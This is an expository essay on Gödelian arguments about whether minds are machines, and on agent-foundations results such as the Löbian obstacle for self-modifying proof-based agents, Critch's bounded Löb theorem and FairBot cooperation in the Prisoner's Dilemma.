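Penrose concludes that mathematicians "are not using a knowably sound algorithm" to find mathematical truth. His argument requires far less interpretation than Lucas's, since it uses only one kind of claim and doesn't add the consequences of those claims. It still requires the claims to be true, which a program's instructions don't guarantee.

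McDermott accepts the conclusion but calls it harmless to artificial intelligence, because mathematicians make mistakes and so nobody should have expected them to use a sound algorithm. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, is willing to grant that our underlying reasoning is sound, and he still sees no threat to artificial intelligence. A sound formal system F that contains enough arithmetic can prove "if F is consistent, then G(F) is true", but it can't prove that F is consistent. If we were such a system, we should expect not to see that F is consistent, especially if F is as complicated as a brain.

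Penrose argues that we could see that F is sound. F consists of axioms and rules, and mathematicians wouldn't rely on rules they found dubious, so they must be able to see that the axioms are true and the rules valid. Chalmers replies that F might be a simulation of a whole brain, which takes in a statement and outputs "yes" or "no". Craig's method produces axioms for the statements such a program accepts, but these axioms may be no easier to evaluate than the program itself.

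The word "sound" also changes meaning in Penrose's book. Feferman found that in one place it covers only claims that programs never halt (Π1 sentences), while elsewhere it covers all arithmetical sentences. The argument depends only on soundness for Π1 sentences, which is equivalent to consistency for a system that contains PA. Penrose accepted the correction.

### Assertions marked as unassailable

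To deal with mistakes, Penrose imagines robot mathematicians that put a star on conclusions they regard as unassailable by their own standards, but not on slips or guesses. He also considers only one kind of starred claim, that a given program never halts.

This is a good rule for choosing assertions. A program can apply it, it doesn't require comparing assertions, and we can set it before looking at what the robots conclude. It determines which outputs count and which sentences they are. But a robot could follow its own standards perfectly and still give a star to a false sentence.

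McDermott asks what in human practice corresponds to the star. He argues that "unassailable" can't mean "provable in a certain formal system", because by Gödel's theorem no such system proves every unassailable statement. It must then be some kind of subjective feeling, and feelings can be wrong. Gottlob Frege was confident of the principles of his logical system until Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction from them. Penrose suggests that mathematicians may since have become more cautious. McDermott objects that Penrose wants unassailability to be "both informal and guaranteed accurate", and doesn't see how it could be.

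Penrose replies that this conflict forces us to give up the computational view. If we can guarantee that a set of rules is sound, we can also guarantee that its Gödel sentence is true, even though the rules cannot prove it. Mathematicians make mistakes, but Penrose says he is concerned with what they can perceive in principle. He argues that individual errors can be corrected, and that if mathematical reasoning were fundamentally unsound, science would collapse too.

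This reply changes the set of sentences under discussion, because the truths that humans could in principle perceive are not the output of any actual mathematician. Perhaps no program can list those truths, but actual mathematicians could still be programs that fall short of the ideal of perceiving them all. Penrose acknowledges this possibility and asks how a merely computational being could strive for a non-computational ideal.

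A simple program already does something like this. The non-halting program of the previous section ends up with exactly the true claims, although no program can list them. The program can't determine which of its current claims are final. Penrose, however, thinks that mathematicians can normally tell, given enough time, whether an argument is correct. His case therefore depends on how reliable that judgement is.

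### Robots that vote

Penrose also tries to remove errors from the starred assertions. As McDermott describes the proposal, any such error is due at least partly to chance, so we simulate all the possible combinations of a robot and its environment, of which there are finitely many, and take a majority vote among the robots. If errors are rare and independent, the majority will almost never be wrong.

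McDermott has two main objections. First, a realistic simulation might have to include billions of copies of the universe. Mathematicians need colleagues, some need a beloved third-grade teacher to get them interested, and others dislike category theory too much to work on it. It isn't clear how we would find the mathematicians in such a simulation or know that they were using stars properly. Second, he sees no reason to believe that the resulting computation would be sound. Voting can't remove an error that most of the robots share, and Kempe's error went uncorrected in print for eleven years.

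Mathematicians might be reliable if they had, say, 500 years to answer a short question about whether a program halts and another 500 to look for mistakes. McDermott accepts Penrose's argument that a program reliable by such a deadline must leave some question unsettled.

But to find that question, we need the reliable program's listing. The listing of a program that simulates Gauss wouldn't do, because a single mathematician isn't reliable enough. We would need to simulate a whole community and its surroundings, and then prove that the simulation never makes a mistake.

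Penrose calls this a tangent. He had argued that only finitely many starred assertions matter, so errors can save the computational view only if a "conspiracy" prevents every computational procedure from removing them all. But a table of the right answers would remove the errors from any finite set. In McDermott's reconstruction, the argument excludes only procedures that are short compared with the questions they have to settle. The table would be far too long for the argument to exclude, so the computational view doesn't need a conspiracy.

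### Believing that a program produces one's conclusions

Penrose has another argument, which doesn't assume that F is actually sound:

1. Suppose that a mathematician believes that F underlies her mathematical understanding.
2. (Bridge) She must then believe that F is sound, because it would be unreasonable to doubt the basis of her own unassailable beliefs.
3. If she believes that F is sound, she also believes G(F).
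4. She knows from Gödel's theorem that a sound F doesn't prove G(F).
5. So she believes something that F doesn't give her, which contradicts her belief that F underlies her understanding.

McDermott rejects the bridge because a person can believe that a program produces her conclusions without believing that they are all true. He says that if someone showed him a program listing and claimed that it embodied him, he would have no reason to think its conclusions were always correct, and good reason to think they weren't. This objection seems decisive if "underlies" means "produces". A person can be confident of each of her conclusions and still expect some of them to be false, like the agent that gave each of 100 claims a probability just above 0.99.

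Penrose comes closest to answering this in his reply to Chalmers. There F contains all the methods of mathematical proof that are in principle accessible to humans, and is not the program that drives someone's brain. He also says that the point of a proof is to instil belief. This reading makes the bridge much more plausible, because accepting a method as a proof means accepting its results. But F is then an idealised set of correct methods, which a listing of someone's brain processes need not describe.

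In the same reply, Penrose gives the argument in a stronger form, with "I am F" as shorthand for "F contains all the humanly accessible methods of proof":

1. Suppose that I am F.
2. (Bridge) Then F is sound, and so is F′, which is F together with the statement "I am F".
3. So G(F′) is true, and F′ doesn't prove it.
4. But I have just derived G(F′) from "I am F" by humanly accessible reasoning, so F′ does prove it.
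5. This is a contradiction, so I am not F.

Chalmers had discussed a similar version, with "I know that I am F" in place of "I am F". He thinks this version avoids the obvious flaws of other Gödelian arguments, and the trouble lies in the assumption that we know we are sound. If a system's beliefs satisfy the three derivability conditions, it contradicts itself by asserting its own consistency. Chalmers shows this with a sentence G equivalent to "I do not believe G", without assuming that the system is a program. He concludes that Penrose blames the contradiction on the wrong premise.

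Penrose replies that a system can trust itself if we restrict what it may assert. He imagines a non-computational system B that asserts every true claim of the form "this program never halts" and nothing else. B can believe, without asserting it, that all its assertions are true. The sentence that would cause trouble isn't a claim of that form, so B never has to assert it.

The example does show that trusting oneself need not lead to a contradiction, but a program can't avoid the contradiction in the same way. If F is a program, "F never outputs G" means that a search through F's outputs never halts, which is the kind of claim that the restriction allows. Penrose can therefore say that consistent programs can't trust themselves in the way that mathematicians do. The second incompleteness theorem already implies the claim about programs. Chalmers denies the claim about mathematicians, since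 he thinks that we may be sound without being able to know it unassailably.

"I am F" also needs a translation, and Penrose admits that one might worry about how a formal system could use it. Suppose F is the theory of a program R, and the decoder replaces "I" with "R". Then "I am F" just means that R's theory is R's theory, so adding it to F changes nothing. With the bridge, F would then prove its own soundness, which no consistent F of this kind can do.

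Penrose summarises this argument in his book through a dialogue with a robot that refuses to stop believing it is infallible and goes mad. McDermott thinks the robot could simply have said, "I guess we must very occasionally make mistakes". Penrose answers that this ignores his separate arguments about errors, most of which he left out of the dialogue to keep it short.

### Being a machine without knowing which one

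In 1967, Paul Benacerraf drew a more modest conclusion from Lucas's argument, namely that if some machine lists exactly what follows from everything he can prove, he cannot prove that it does. Suppose he could. He can also see that whatever he can prove is true, so he can prove that the machine's theory is consistent, and the machine must list that statement too. By the second incompleteness theorem, its theory is then inconsistent, which contradicts the assumption that whatever he can prove is true.

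The contradiction doesn't show that he isn't a machine, because he may be one and be unable to prove which one. Benacerraf remarked that if he is a Turing machine, his nature prevents him from following Socrates's advice to know himself.

Chalmers points out that a person who learned from a brain examination that F captures his reasoning would be using perception, which goes beyond the resources of F. He could then learn that F is consistent without contradiction, because a contradiction would arise only if F could establish its own consistency without outside evidence. We can't discover by introspection which formal system we are. This is another reason to specify an agent's inputs before collecting its assertions.

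Gödel had a similar view. In a 1951 lecture, which Feferman quotes, he concluded only that either the human mind infinitely surpasses every finite machine or some mathematical problems are absolutely unsolvable. In a remark he presented to the logician Hao Wang in 1972, which Krajewski quotes, he allowed that a theorem-proving machine equivalent to mathematical intuition may exist, and that people may even discover it empirically. But he said that nobody could prove that it is equivalent or that all its theorems are correct.

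Penrose grants that such a machine is logically possible but finds it far-fetched. It would have to handle questions that ordinary set theory can't settle, and such questions made no difference to our ancestors' survival. He thinks natural selection favoured a general, non-computational ability to understand. But it could also have favoured a general-purpose program for reasoning, which people later applied to set theory. Penrose adds that people who built mathematical robots would know the procedures that produced them, however complicated the robots became. That knowledge would help us identify the program, but it wouldn't show that the program's conclusions were true.

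In two papers published in 2018, the philosopher Peter Koellner worked out what follows for an idealised mind. The axioms he uses say, among other things, that whatever the mind can know is true and that it can know the consequences of what it knows. They give different results for three claims that are easy to confuse:

| Claim about the idealised mind | Is it consistent with the axioms? |
|---|---|
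| Some program lists exactly the arithmetical sentences that the mind can know | yes |
| The mind can know that some program does this | yes |
| There is a particular program of which the mind can know that it does this | no |

William Reinhardt proved the negative result in 1985, and Timothy Carlson proved in 2000 that the claim in the middle row is consistent. So even an ideal mind could know that it is a machine, as long as it couldn't know which one.

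Gödel's either-or claim also follows from the axioms. If a program lists exactly the sentences the mind can know, those sentences are all true and therefore consistent. Their Gödel sentence is then true but unknowable, and its negation is false and so also unknowable. Koellner found that Penrose's later argument needs a notion of truth that applies to statements about truth and knowledge. He constructed a theory with such a notion, and Penrose's argument fails in it. The theory proves Gödel's either-or claim, but neither half of it.

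These results don't provide the missing bridge for actual people. Koellner's mind knows only truths because the axioms say so.

### Winning a contest by being told

If Lucas's game were actually played, the human player would receive a machine's program and have to produce the machine's Gödel sentence as true. Someone would also have to tell the player what the machine is doing, because the program alone doesn't determine that. Visser shows that this information can reveal the answer.

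Suppose a machine writes sentences on its designated tape and keeps adding their consequences, but erases some sentences whenever it finds a contradiction. If it never finds one, its tape looks like that of a machine that never withdraws anything. If the organisers tell the human, as part of the rules, that this machine only ever adds sentences, a human who understands the program can infer that it will never find a contradiction. So its sentences are consistent, and their Gödel sentence is true. Visser calls this a "dishonest advantage", because the human learns from the organisers that the theory is consistent. A second machine with the same information could draw the same conclusion.

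The same construction works with Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. A machine can list the theorems of PA while it searches for a counterexample, and erase its tape if it finds one. Anyone who learns that this machine never erases its tape also learns that the conjecture is true.

Visser states that the general question, whether an arbitrary Turing machine lists sentences in the prescribed way, is "complete Π2". That means that it has Π2 form and that a program can turn every other Π2 question into a case of it. He doesn't give the proof, but a short argument shows why:

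1. A machine works as prescribed if, for every n, there is a stage by which it has written n sentences, and it never erases any. This is a Π2 condition. Requiring the machine to write all the consequences of its sentences as well doesn't make it more complicated.
2. Conversely, take any Π2 question, which asks whether every number a has a suitable number b. Build a machine that writes the nth theorem of PA only after it has found a suitable b for each a from 0 to n.
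3. If the answer to the question is yes, the machine lists all of PA's theorems. If the answer is no, it gets stuck after finitely many.

So even someone who could always tell whether a given program halts on a given input couldn't decide every case. The organisers who certify that a machine is following the rules may need more mathematical power than either player.

One way to make the contest fairer is to use a single machine whose workings everyone understands. The mechanist enters a Σ1 formula that picks out some axioms, and the machine lists what follows from them. It would do this even if the axioms were inconsistent, so being told that the machine works properly doesn't help the human determine whether the axioms are consistent. The human has to find that out independently, and Visser doesn't see how to do so without cheating. He also says that someone would have to show that restricting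 the contest to this machine is acceptable.

In another version, the human and the machine must each prove their own consistency. If human proof by definition yields only truths, then what humans can prove is consistent, and saying so requires no special power. If humans may make mistakes and withdraw them, it is only fair to let machines do the same, and some machines that do, such as the Feferman machine, prove their own consistency.

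### The Knower paradox

Schwarz has a different objection. Gödelian arguments assume that we can reason coherently about everything we know, and an old paradox casts doubt on this. Add to the language of arithmetic a predicate K(x), meaning "I know the sentence with code x". Since nobody can know a falsehood, K(⌜A⌝) → A should hold for every sentence A. Five lines are enough:

1. G ↔ ¬K(⌜G⌝) (diagonal lemma)
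2. K(⌜G⌝) → G (only truths are known)
3. K(⌜G⌝) → ¬K(⌜G⌝) (lines 1 and 2)
4. ¬K(⌜G⌝) (line 3)
5. G (lines 1 and 4)

This is a proof of G from premises that I seem to know. By following it, I should come to know G, but according to line 4, I don't. The argument doesn't assume that a program can list what I know, or that I know which sentences I know.

According to Schwarz, the easiest way out is to deny that I come to know G by following the proof. But Lucas relies on much the same assumption when he says that anyone who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the Gödel sentence is true. Schwarz himself suspects that our concepts of mathematical knowledge and belief are subtly inconsistent, which does little harm in most contexts but makes them a poor basis for philosophical arguments.

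Lucas could correctly reply that his Gödel sentence, unlike the G of the paradox, is purely arithmetical and doesn't mention knowledge. But his reason for accepting the sentence relies on a principle about knowledge. If F is supposed to contain everything I know, I infer that F is consistent from the principle that whatever I know is true, which the paradox also uses.

Hüseyin, a commenter on Schwarz's post, doubted that a predicate added to arithmetic could express knowledge in the ordinary sense. Schwarz replied that he was only introducing a symbol that stands for knowledge, not trying to define knowledge by axioms. If such a symbol were impossible, no language that can express elementary arithmetic could also have a word for knowledge, which would be a dramatic conclusion.

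Alexander, the commenter who found the gap in Schwarz's argument about belief, suggested that G might be too long and complicated for a human to believe. He conceded that cleverer beings could believe it, and the paradox would still arise for them.

His other reply, which is more damaging, replaces "I know A" with "A is true and the sky is blue". The same five lines then prove the new G, and also that either G is not true or the sky is not blue. We have proved G, so it is true, and therefore the sky is not blue. This looks like a version of the Liar paradox ("this sentence is false"), and the Knower may get its force from the same source, because knowledge also requires truth. Schwarz agreed that this makes the Knower less surprising, and said it was partly why he was interested in belief, which doesn't require truth.

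Alexander then offered a variant that is harder to attribute to the Liar paradox. Let G be equivalent to "G is not consistent with what I know". If G were true, it would be inconsistent with what I know, but no truth can be inconsistent with what I know. So G is false, which means it is consistent with what I know. But I have just proved that G is false, so I seem to know this, and G is then inconsistent with what I know after all.

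## Agents built to act on proofs

The Gödelian arguments depend on linking a program to a theory that nobody wrote into it. Researchers in agent foundations study programs whose designers supply the theory. Such an agent searches for a proof, in a stated theory T, that an action meets its goal, and takes the action only if it finds one. In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff analysed such agents and described a difficulty they named the Löbian obstacle.

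This design settles most of the interpretation in advance. The agent asserts a sentence when its proof checker accepts a proof of it, the sentences are already formal, and T's rules determine what follows from them. The agent's output set is small because it contains only the sentences whose proofs it has checked. But predicting the agent before it runs requires considering every theorem of T, since it might find any of them.

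### A suggester and a verifier

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe an agent with three parts:

- A fallback policy gives a default action for each observation, such as doing nothing.
- A suggester, which may be clever but which nobody fully trusts, proposes a different action. It also supplies a proof in T that the expected utility of this action (the average value of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities) is at least as high as that of the fallback action.
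- A verifier checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise it takes the fallback action.

T could be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. The agent only needs a definition of expected utility that the proofs can use, so it never has to calculate an expected utility.

If everything T proves is true, this agent does at least as well as its fallback policy, because it takes a different action only if T proves that action is no worse. The design is close to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a proposed program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is an improvement.

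### Deriving the Löbian obstacle

Suppose one of the actions open to the agent is to replace itself with a successor. The successor has the same three parts and acts on proofs in a theory T′. To choose this action, the agent needs a proof in T that it is at least as good as the agent's own fallback action. The obvious proof goes like this:

1. The value of building the successor is the expected value of what the successor will do. (T proves this from a description of the environment.)
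2. The successor's fallback policy is at least as good as the agent's current fallback action. (T proves this too.)
3. Whatever the successor observes, it either takes its fallback action or takes some action a for which T′ proves "a is at least as good as the fallback action". (T proves this from the successor's code.)
4. If T′ proves that a is at least as good as the fallback action, then a is at least as good.
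5. So the successor does at least as well as its fallback policy, and by steps 1 and 2 the agent may build it.

This argument convinced us to trust the original agent, but now the agent has to carry it out inside T, and step 4 is the problem. If T′ is T, then by Löb's theorem T can prove step 4 for a particular action only if it already proves that this action is at least as good as the fallback. The agent doesn't know which action its successor will choose, so T would have to prove this for every possible action. As Fallenstein and Soares point out, the fallback policy would then be the worst policy there is. If T proved the corresponding conditional for every sentence, not only for sentences about actions, it would prove its own consistency and therefore be inconsistent.

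So an agent that uses a consistent T can't justify even a trivial rewrite in this way. In this model, leaving its code unchanged is also a choice of successor, so the agent has the same trouble trusting its future self.

The obstacle is that the agent can't approve all of the successor's future proofs in advance. If the successor shows it a particular proof in T, the agent can check the proof and accept the conclusion. The agent can also trust a successor whose actions it can work out for itself.

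### The button that nobody presses

Fallenstein and Soares use an example they call the procrastination paradox to show what goes wrong if we give the agent the missing step as an axiom and hope that the inconsistency never matters. An agent wants someone to press a button eventually but doesn't care when. It can press the button now or wait, and if it waits, it will be in the same situation at the next time step.

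Suppose pressing the button is the fallback action and is worth 1, while waiting is worth whatever the same agent achieves at the next step. With the axiom, T proves that the agent at the next step will do at least as well as its fallback policy, and so that waiting is worth at least 1. The suggester can return this proof, and the agent waits. The same thing happens at every later step, so the agent never presses the button.

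If T is ZFC without the extra axiom, the proof fails and the agent presses the button. The Löbian obstacle therefore protects the agent from the paradox, and a good solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back. The informal reasoning doesn't involve proofs and requires only that the agent trust its successor's reasoning enough. A proposal by Paul Christiano and others, which used probabilities instead of proofs, turned out to have almost the same problem.

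One partial solution uses a different theory for each successor. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let each later theory be the previous one plus the statement that everything the previous one proves is true. An agent that uses T₇ can build a successor that uses T₆, and so on. The seventh successor uses ZFC, and this argument can't justify building another.

A more promising solution is an infinite sequence of sound theories, each of which proves that all Π1 theorems of the next are true. "At every time t, the AI has not destroyed the world by t" is a Π1 sentence if the environment is computable. With this sequence, the agent can justify rewrites indefinitely. This doesn't contradict Löb's theorem, because no theory in the sequence proves that its own Π1 theorems are true. But the agent trusts its successor only about Π1 sentences, so its designers have to state its goal as one. Fallenstein and Soares outline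 how to do this for a discounted sum of future utilities.

### What the critics say

In online debates about this research, critics have questioned whether the obstacle matters for agents that don't rely on formal proofs. People predict their own behaviour fairly well by extrapolating from experience, without first proving that their reasoning is sound. A machine could do the same, and the critics saw no reason why it should run into Löb's theorem when people don't.

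Another objection comes from program analysis, in which programs prove facts about other programs. An analyser takes a program and a specification, such as "never reads memory before allocating it", and returns a proof that the program meets the specification, a counterexample, or "unsure". It can examine its own code in the same way as any other program. Rice's theorem rules out an analyser that gives the right answer for every program, but an agent doesn't need one, because it can propose a different successor if the analyser is unsure about the first.

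One critic described how an agent might prove that replacing its procedure for choosing actions would, after some point, always give higher utility. The agent divides the possible states of the world into finitely many groups and lists every transition between groups that might occur. Including some transitions that never happen does no harm, because the proof then covers more cases than necessary. This reduces the question to one about a finite automaton, which a program can settle. The agent can choose its new procedure so that this method works.

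More recently, a commenter suggested keeping the top level of a learning system fixed and letting only the levels below it become more powerful. The system would then never have to approve a replacement for the part that gives approval.

### What the defenders say, and the interpretation they need

Defenders of the research replied that the critics had confused two problems. Rice's theorem is about deciding a property for all programs, while the Löbian obstacle can arise for a single successor that differs only trivially from its predecessor. The obstacle comes from the failure of the inference "it will do only what it proves safe, so what it does will be safe". One critic proposed requiring a proof for every rewrite, but the research started from that requirement.

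They also argued that program analysers avoid the obstacle because they are limited. One defender had written a checker for programs that run on a stack machine. He devised the form of the proof, which tracked the possible types of the stack items after each instruction, and the checker filled in the details. A general agent would have to devise new forms of proof, and it couldn't foresee all those its successor might devise. People's predictions about themselves often fail. An agent that rewrote itself a billion times would need far more confidence in each rewrite than ordinary human reasoning provides, and the defender who made this point knew of no way to get it except formal proof.

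The critics are right that an agent can prove many useful facts about a successor, and the obstacle doesn't arise for a successor simple enough to analyse directly. The defenders' case is strongest when the successor will reason in ways its predecessor can't anticipate. The predecessor then needs some general grounds for trusting that reasoning, though it is less clear that those grounds must include a proof.

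Some defenders go further and hold that any agent able to endorse its own reasoning faces the same question. This claim has to be interpreted before it can be a theorem. Let T be the agent's conclusions, closed under logic and including Robinson arithmetic, and let □A be a sentence of T's language that means "I conclude A". Suppose the agent endorses its reasoning, so that T proves □A → A for every A, and recognises each of its own conclusions, as condition D1 requires. Then T is inconsistent. The reasoning of the Knower paradox, with "I conclude" in place of "I know", gives a sentence L for which T proves both L and ¬□L. Since T proves L, it also proves □L by D1, which contradicts ¬□L.

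This argument doesn't assume that the agent searches for proofs or that a program can list the agent's conclusions, so in this form the defenders' claim applies well beyond the agents they study.

But the interpretation requires strong assumptions. A person who thinks "my reasoning is usually reliable" hasn't endorsed every conclusion, and we may have no formula that expresses what they mean by "my reasoning". An agent might also endorse only its conclusions about which actions are safe. The Knower argument doesn't apply to this case, because L isn't about actions. Löb's theorem does apply, but only if D2 and D3 also hold. If PA is consistent, for example, the theorem fails for Rosser's predicate, because PA proves "if 0 = S0 is provable, then 0 = S0" but doesn't prove 0 = S0.

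### Judging successors without proofs

Some recent work replaces the proof with an estimate of expected utility. An agent "tiles" if it approves of successors that make decisions the way it does. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* considers an agent that has to know, to within some error ε, which option its future self will find best. The note shows that this error does not grow when carried over to the final comparison, so no self-modification looks better than leaving the agent alone by more than ε, provided that the same error limit holds for every observation a self-modification could lead to.

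The result doesn't guarantee that the agent will tile. The error will remain an obstacle unless it shrinks to zero as the agent learns. The agent no longer needs a proof of its own soundness, but it still needs some reason to think it is right about its future self.

Self-modifying programs that researchers have built rely on tests. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, a paper at the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, Wang, Piękos and colleagues discuss coding agents that edit their own code. Such systems build a tree of modified versions and usually continue from those that score best on a software engineering benchmark. Wang and colleagues find that an agent's score doesn't match its potential for further self-improvement well, so a good score appears to be rather weak evidence about the agent's later rewrites. They propose a measure inspired by the biological concept of a clade, an ancestor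 together with all its descendants. Löb's theorem doesn't limit this method because the method involves no claim that the agent's theorems are true.

### Trust as a belief outside the theory

Rogers argues in *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* that the obstacle arises from putting a belief in the wrong place. A logic consists of symbols and rules, and its formulas have no meaning until we map them to things in the world. Soundness is a claim about that map. A chess program whose rules omit castling can follow those rules perfectly and still reach false conclusions about a game, and we can explain this without Löb's theorem.

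Rogers concludes that L can't express its own soundness, because L's formulas don't describe the map. The agent must hold a "metalogical" belief that L is sound and test this belief by experience. Once it has the belief, it can accept a proof in L from any source, including a successor, just as it accepts its own.

A commenter replied that this appears to produce a larger logic, L′, made up of L plus the belief that L is sound. An agent with L′ can trust agents that use L, but it still can't trust agents that use L′, including itself. If the added belief is instead "L plus this very belief is sound", then L′ includes the belief that it is itself sound, which makes it inconsistent if it contains enough arithmetic. The commenter also pointed out that Tarski's work shows both why L can't define truth for its own sentences and how a stronger logic can define it for them. The map from L to the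 world can therefore appear in a formal theory other than L.

Rogers answered that the agent's reasoning doesn't change. Both the agent and its successor may hold the extra belief, but they accept only proofs in L. The commenter then asked what the belief does. If the agent holds the belief without using it, the agent behaves exactly like the one in the original argument, and the same theorem applies.

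The reply is convincing as a point about design. Let L be PA, and suppose the agent is deciding whether to build a successor that acts on PA's proofs:

- If the agent decides using PA alone, it can't complete step 4 of the argument above, whatever else it believes.
- If it decides using PA together with the belief that PA is sound, it can build the successor. But the successor, which acts on PA alone, can't justify building another like itself. This is the descending sequence of theories again, with one step.

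Rogers's proposal works better for delegating proofs than for delegating decisions. If a successor has found a proof of A in PA, then A was already a theorem of PA, so an agent that accepts each such report adds nothing to its theory and avoids having to search for the proof itself. But to decide beforehand whether to put the successor in charge, the agent needs the conditional "if the successor proves A, then A" for sentences that nobody has proved yet.

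The two also disagreed about what trust is. Rogers accepted the mathematics but thought that any definition under which an agent can't trust itself must be a bad one. The commenter understood trust as willingness to rely on someone for critical tasks. Much later, the commenter conceded that it had been unproductive to insist on a definition that makes the obstacle unavoidable, and noted that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had claimed only that Löb's theorem seems at first to present one.

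### The theory an agent runs on and the theory it states

During this exchange, the commenter distinguished what an agent "alieves" from what it believes. An agent alieves a logic if the logic is built into the way it reasons, much as a cyclist knows how to ride. It believes in a logic if it would endorse that logic when asked, much as a physicist can explain why a bicycle stays up. We can call the first the theory an agent runs on and the second the theory it says is sound.

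| Agent | Theory it runs on | Does it state that a theory is sound? |
|---|---|---|
| Chess program | the rules of chess | no |
| Agent that acts on PA's proofs | PA | it can for Robinson arithmetic, but not for PA |
| Agent that acts on PA plus "whatever PA proves is true" | that larger theory | it can for PA, but not for the larger theory |

The two theories come from different interpretations of the same program. We find the theory it runs on by counting a sentence as asserted when the program acts on it. We find the theory it says is sound by looking at which theories it endorses when asked. For an ordinary proof-based agent that is consistent, these can't be the same theory. An agent that says "everything ZFC proves is true" because it has proved this must be running on a theory stronger than ZFC.

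This explains part of the disagreement. A mathematician who says that PA is sound is stating a theory, but we can't infer anything from this about the theory the mathematician runs on. The commenter allowed for an agent in which some other process, perhaps a learned one, decides when to rely on logic. Such an agent may not run on any formal theory. The commenter thought this was a legitimate response to the obstacle, but an unsatisfying one for people who want to use logic to describe how an agent decides.

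### The car that takes the slow route

Löb's theorem can also affect an agent that has no successor. An online parable describes an autonomous car that can reach its destination at 1pm by a fast route or at 2pm by a slow one. The car has an accurate map and an accurate description of its own program. It lists every sentence of the form "if I take the fast route, I arrive at x, and if I take the slow route, I arrive at y", where x and y can be 1pm, 2pm or 3pm. It shuffles the nine sentences and searches for a proof of each in turn, up to a million characters long. When it finds a proof, it takes the route with the earlier arrival time in that sentence.

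Suppose the first sentence after shuffling is P: "if I take the fast route, I arrive at 3pm, and if I take the slow route, I arrive at 2pm". The car can reason as follows:

1. Suppose that P has a proof of at most a million characters.
2. The car will then find it and take the slow route, because 2pm is earlier than 3pm.
3. According to the map, it will arrive at 2pm. So "if I take the slow route, I arrive at 2pm" is true.
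4. It won't take the fast route. So "if I take the fast route, I arrive at 3pm" is true, because a conditional with a false first part is true.
5. So if P has such a proof, P is true.

If Löb's theorem applies, the car can prove P, and it takes the slow route. This can happen even if the theory is sound, because P is true of a car that takes the slow route. The fault is in the design, which treats "if I take the fast route" as a guide to what would happen on a route the car never takes.

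A commenter objected that Löb's theorem doesn't apply, because the theorem is about theories that contain all their consequences, and this prover stops at a million characters. The objection is correct for the ordinary theorem. T proves "if P has a proof of at most a million characters, then P" for every sentence P. If there is such a proof, T proves P, and the conditional follows. If there isn't, T can prove that by ruling out each string of at most a million characters, and the conditional again follows. So if the ordinary theorem applied to this conditional, T would prove everything.

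### Löb's theorem with a limit on proof length

Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proves a version that does apply to limited provers. Instead of one fixed limit, it considers all limits at once. Let □ₖA mean that A has a proof of at most k characters, and let p(k) be a formula about the number k. The theorem states:

If T proves ∀k (□_f(k) p(k) → p(k)), then there is a threshold K such that T proves that p(k) holds for every k greater than K.

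Here f(k) is the permitted length of a proof of p(k). The theorem needs T to represent computable functions, to allow abbreviations in proofs, and to write the number k with roughly log k symbols. Ordinary binary notation does this, but PA's official numerals don't, because they need k copies of S. It also needs bounded counterparts of the derivability conditions:

| Ordinary step | Bounded version |
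|---|---|
| D1: if T proves A, then T proves □A | a proof of A with k characters gives a proof of □ₖA with at most E(k) characters |
| D2: modus ponens inside □ | combining a proof of A → B with a proof of A adds only a constant number of characters |
| D3: □A → □□A | if A has a proof of at most k characters, then □ₖA has one of at most E(k) characters, and T proves this |
| from "for all k, A(k)" to a particular case | the proof of the particular case grows only in proportion to log k |

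The function E measures how much longer a proof becomes when it is described in T. The main condition on f is that, for every constant c, f(k) eventually exceeds every fixed multiple of E(c log k). Critch expects E(k) to grow only in proportion to k in well-designed theorem provers. If so, f(k) = k easily meets the condition.

The proof follows that of Löb's theorem while keeping track of lengths. It uses a smaller limit g(k) and a formula ψ(k) that is equivalent to "if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k)". The usual steps lead to a single proof, of fixed length, that ψ(k) holds for all large k. Proving ψ(k) for a particular k adds little more than the number k itself, so for large k the whole proof fits within g(k) characters. T can prove that it fits, and p(k) follows.

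For the car, let the limit be k instead of a million, and let p(k) be the sentence P about the car with that limit. The five steps don't depend on the number, so one proof covers every k, and f(k) is k. By Critch's theorem, T proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. If T and the map are correct, p(k) is true for these k, and a car with a limit above the threshold doesn't take the fast route, because that route would get it there at 1pm, not 3pm.

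So the commenter was right about the original theorem, but limiting the prover doesn't make the design safe. Whether a limit of a million characters is enough for the car to go wrong depends on the threshold, which the theorem doesn't give. If g(k) is the square root of k, a limit of a million leaves 1,000 characters for the proof of ψ(k). Writing k takes only about 20 binary digits, but the fixed part of the proof may well be longer than 1,000 characters. Letting the car search longer proofs wouldn't help, since a high enough limit guarantees the mistake.

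Limits on proof length also change the problem of successors. If a successor uses only proofs of up to a million characters, T can prove that the successor's conclusions will all be true, by the same exhaustive check as above. But the predecessor has to find a proof of this within its own length limit, and the exhaustive check would be far too long.

### Programs that read each other's code

The same theorem can be useful. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In Critch's version, each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. But suppose the players are programs that can read each other's code before choosing.

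Critch studies a program called FairBot, which searches for a proof of at most k characters that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If the proof system is sound, no opponent can defect against a FairBot that cooperates. If two identical programs instead cooperated only with exact copies of themselves, adding a comment to one of them would make both defect.

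Two FairBots cooperate with each other if k is large enough, even though each seems to be waiting for a proof about the other. According to Critch, dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists either predicted that both would run out of time and defect, or gave an invalid argument for cooperation. Let p(k) be "FairBot cooperates with FairBot when the limit is k". If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, each program finds it and cooperates, so p(k) is true. This implication holds for every k, so the bounded theorem gives p(k) for all large k.

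Critch extends the result to programs that aren't copies of each other. Each program must cooperate whenever it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, and the maximum length of the proofs it considers must grow fast enough with the length of the opponent's code. The programs can be written in different languages, and the result doesn't depend on anything else about how they work.

FairBot and the car both make "if this has a short proof, it is true" hold through their own actions, since each does what it is proved to do. An agent judging a successor usually can't do this, because whether the successor's action is at least as good as the fallback action depends on the world, and finding a proof doesn't make it so.

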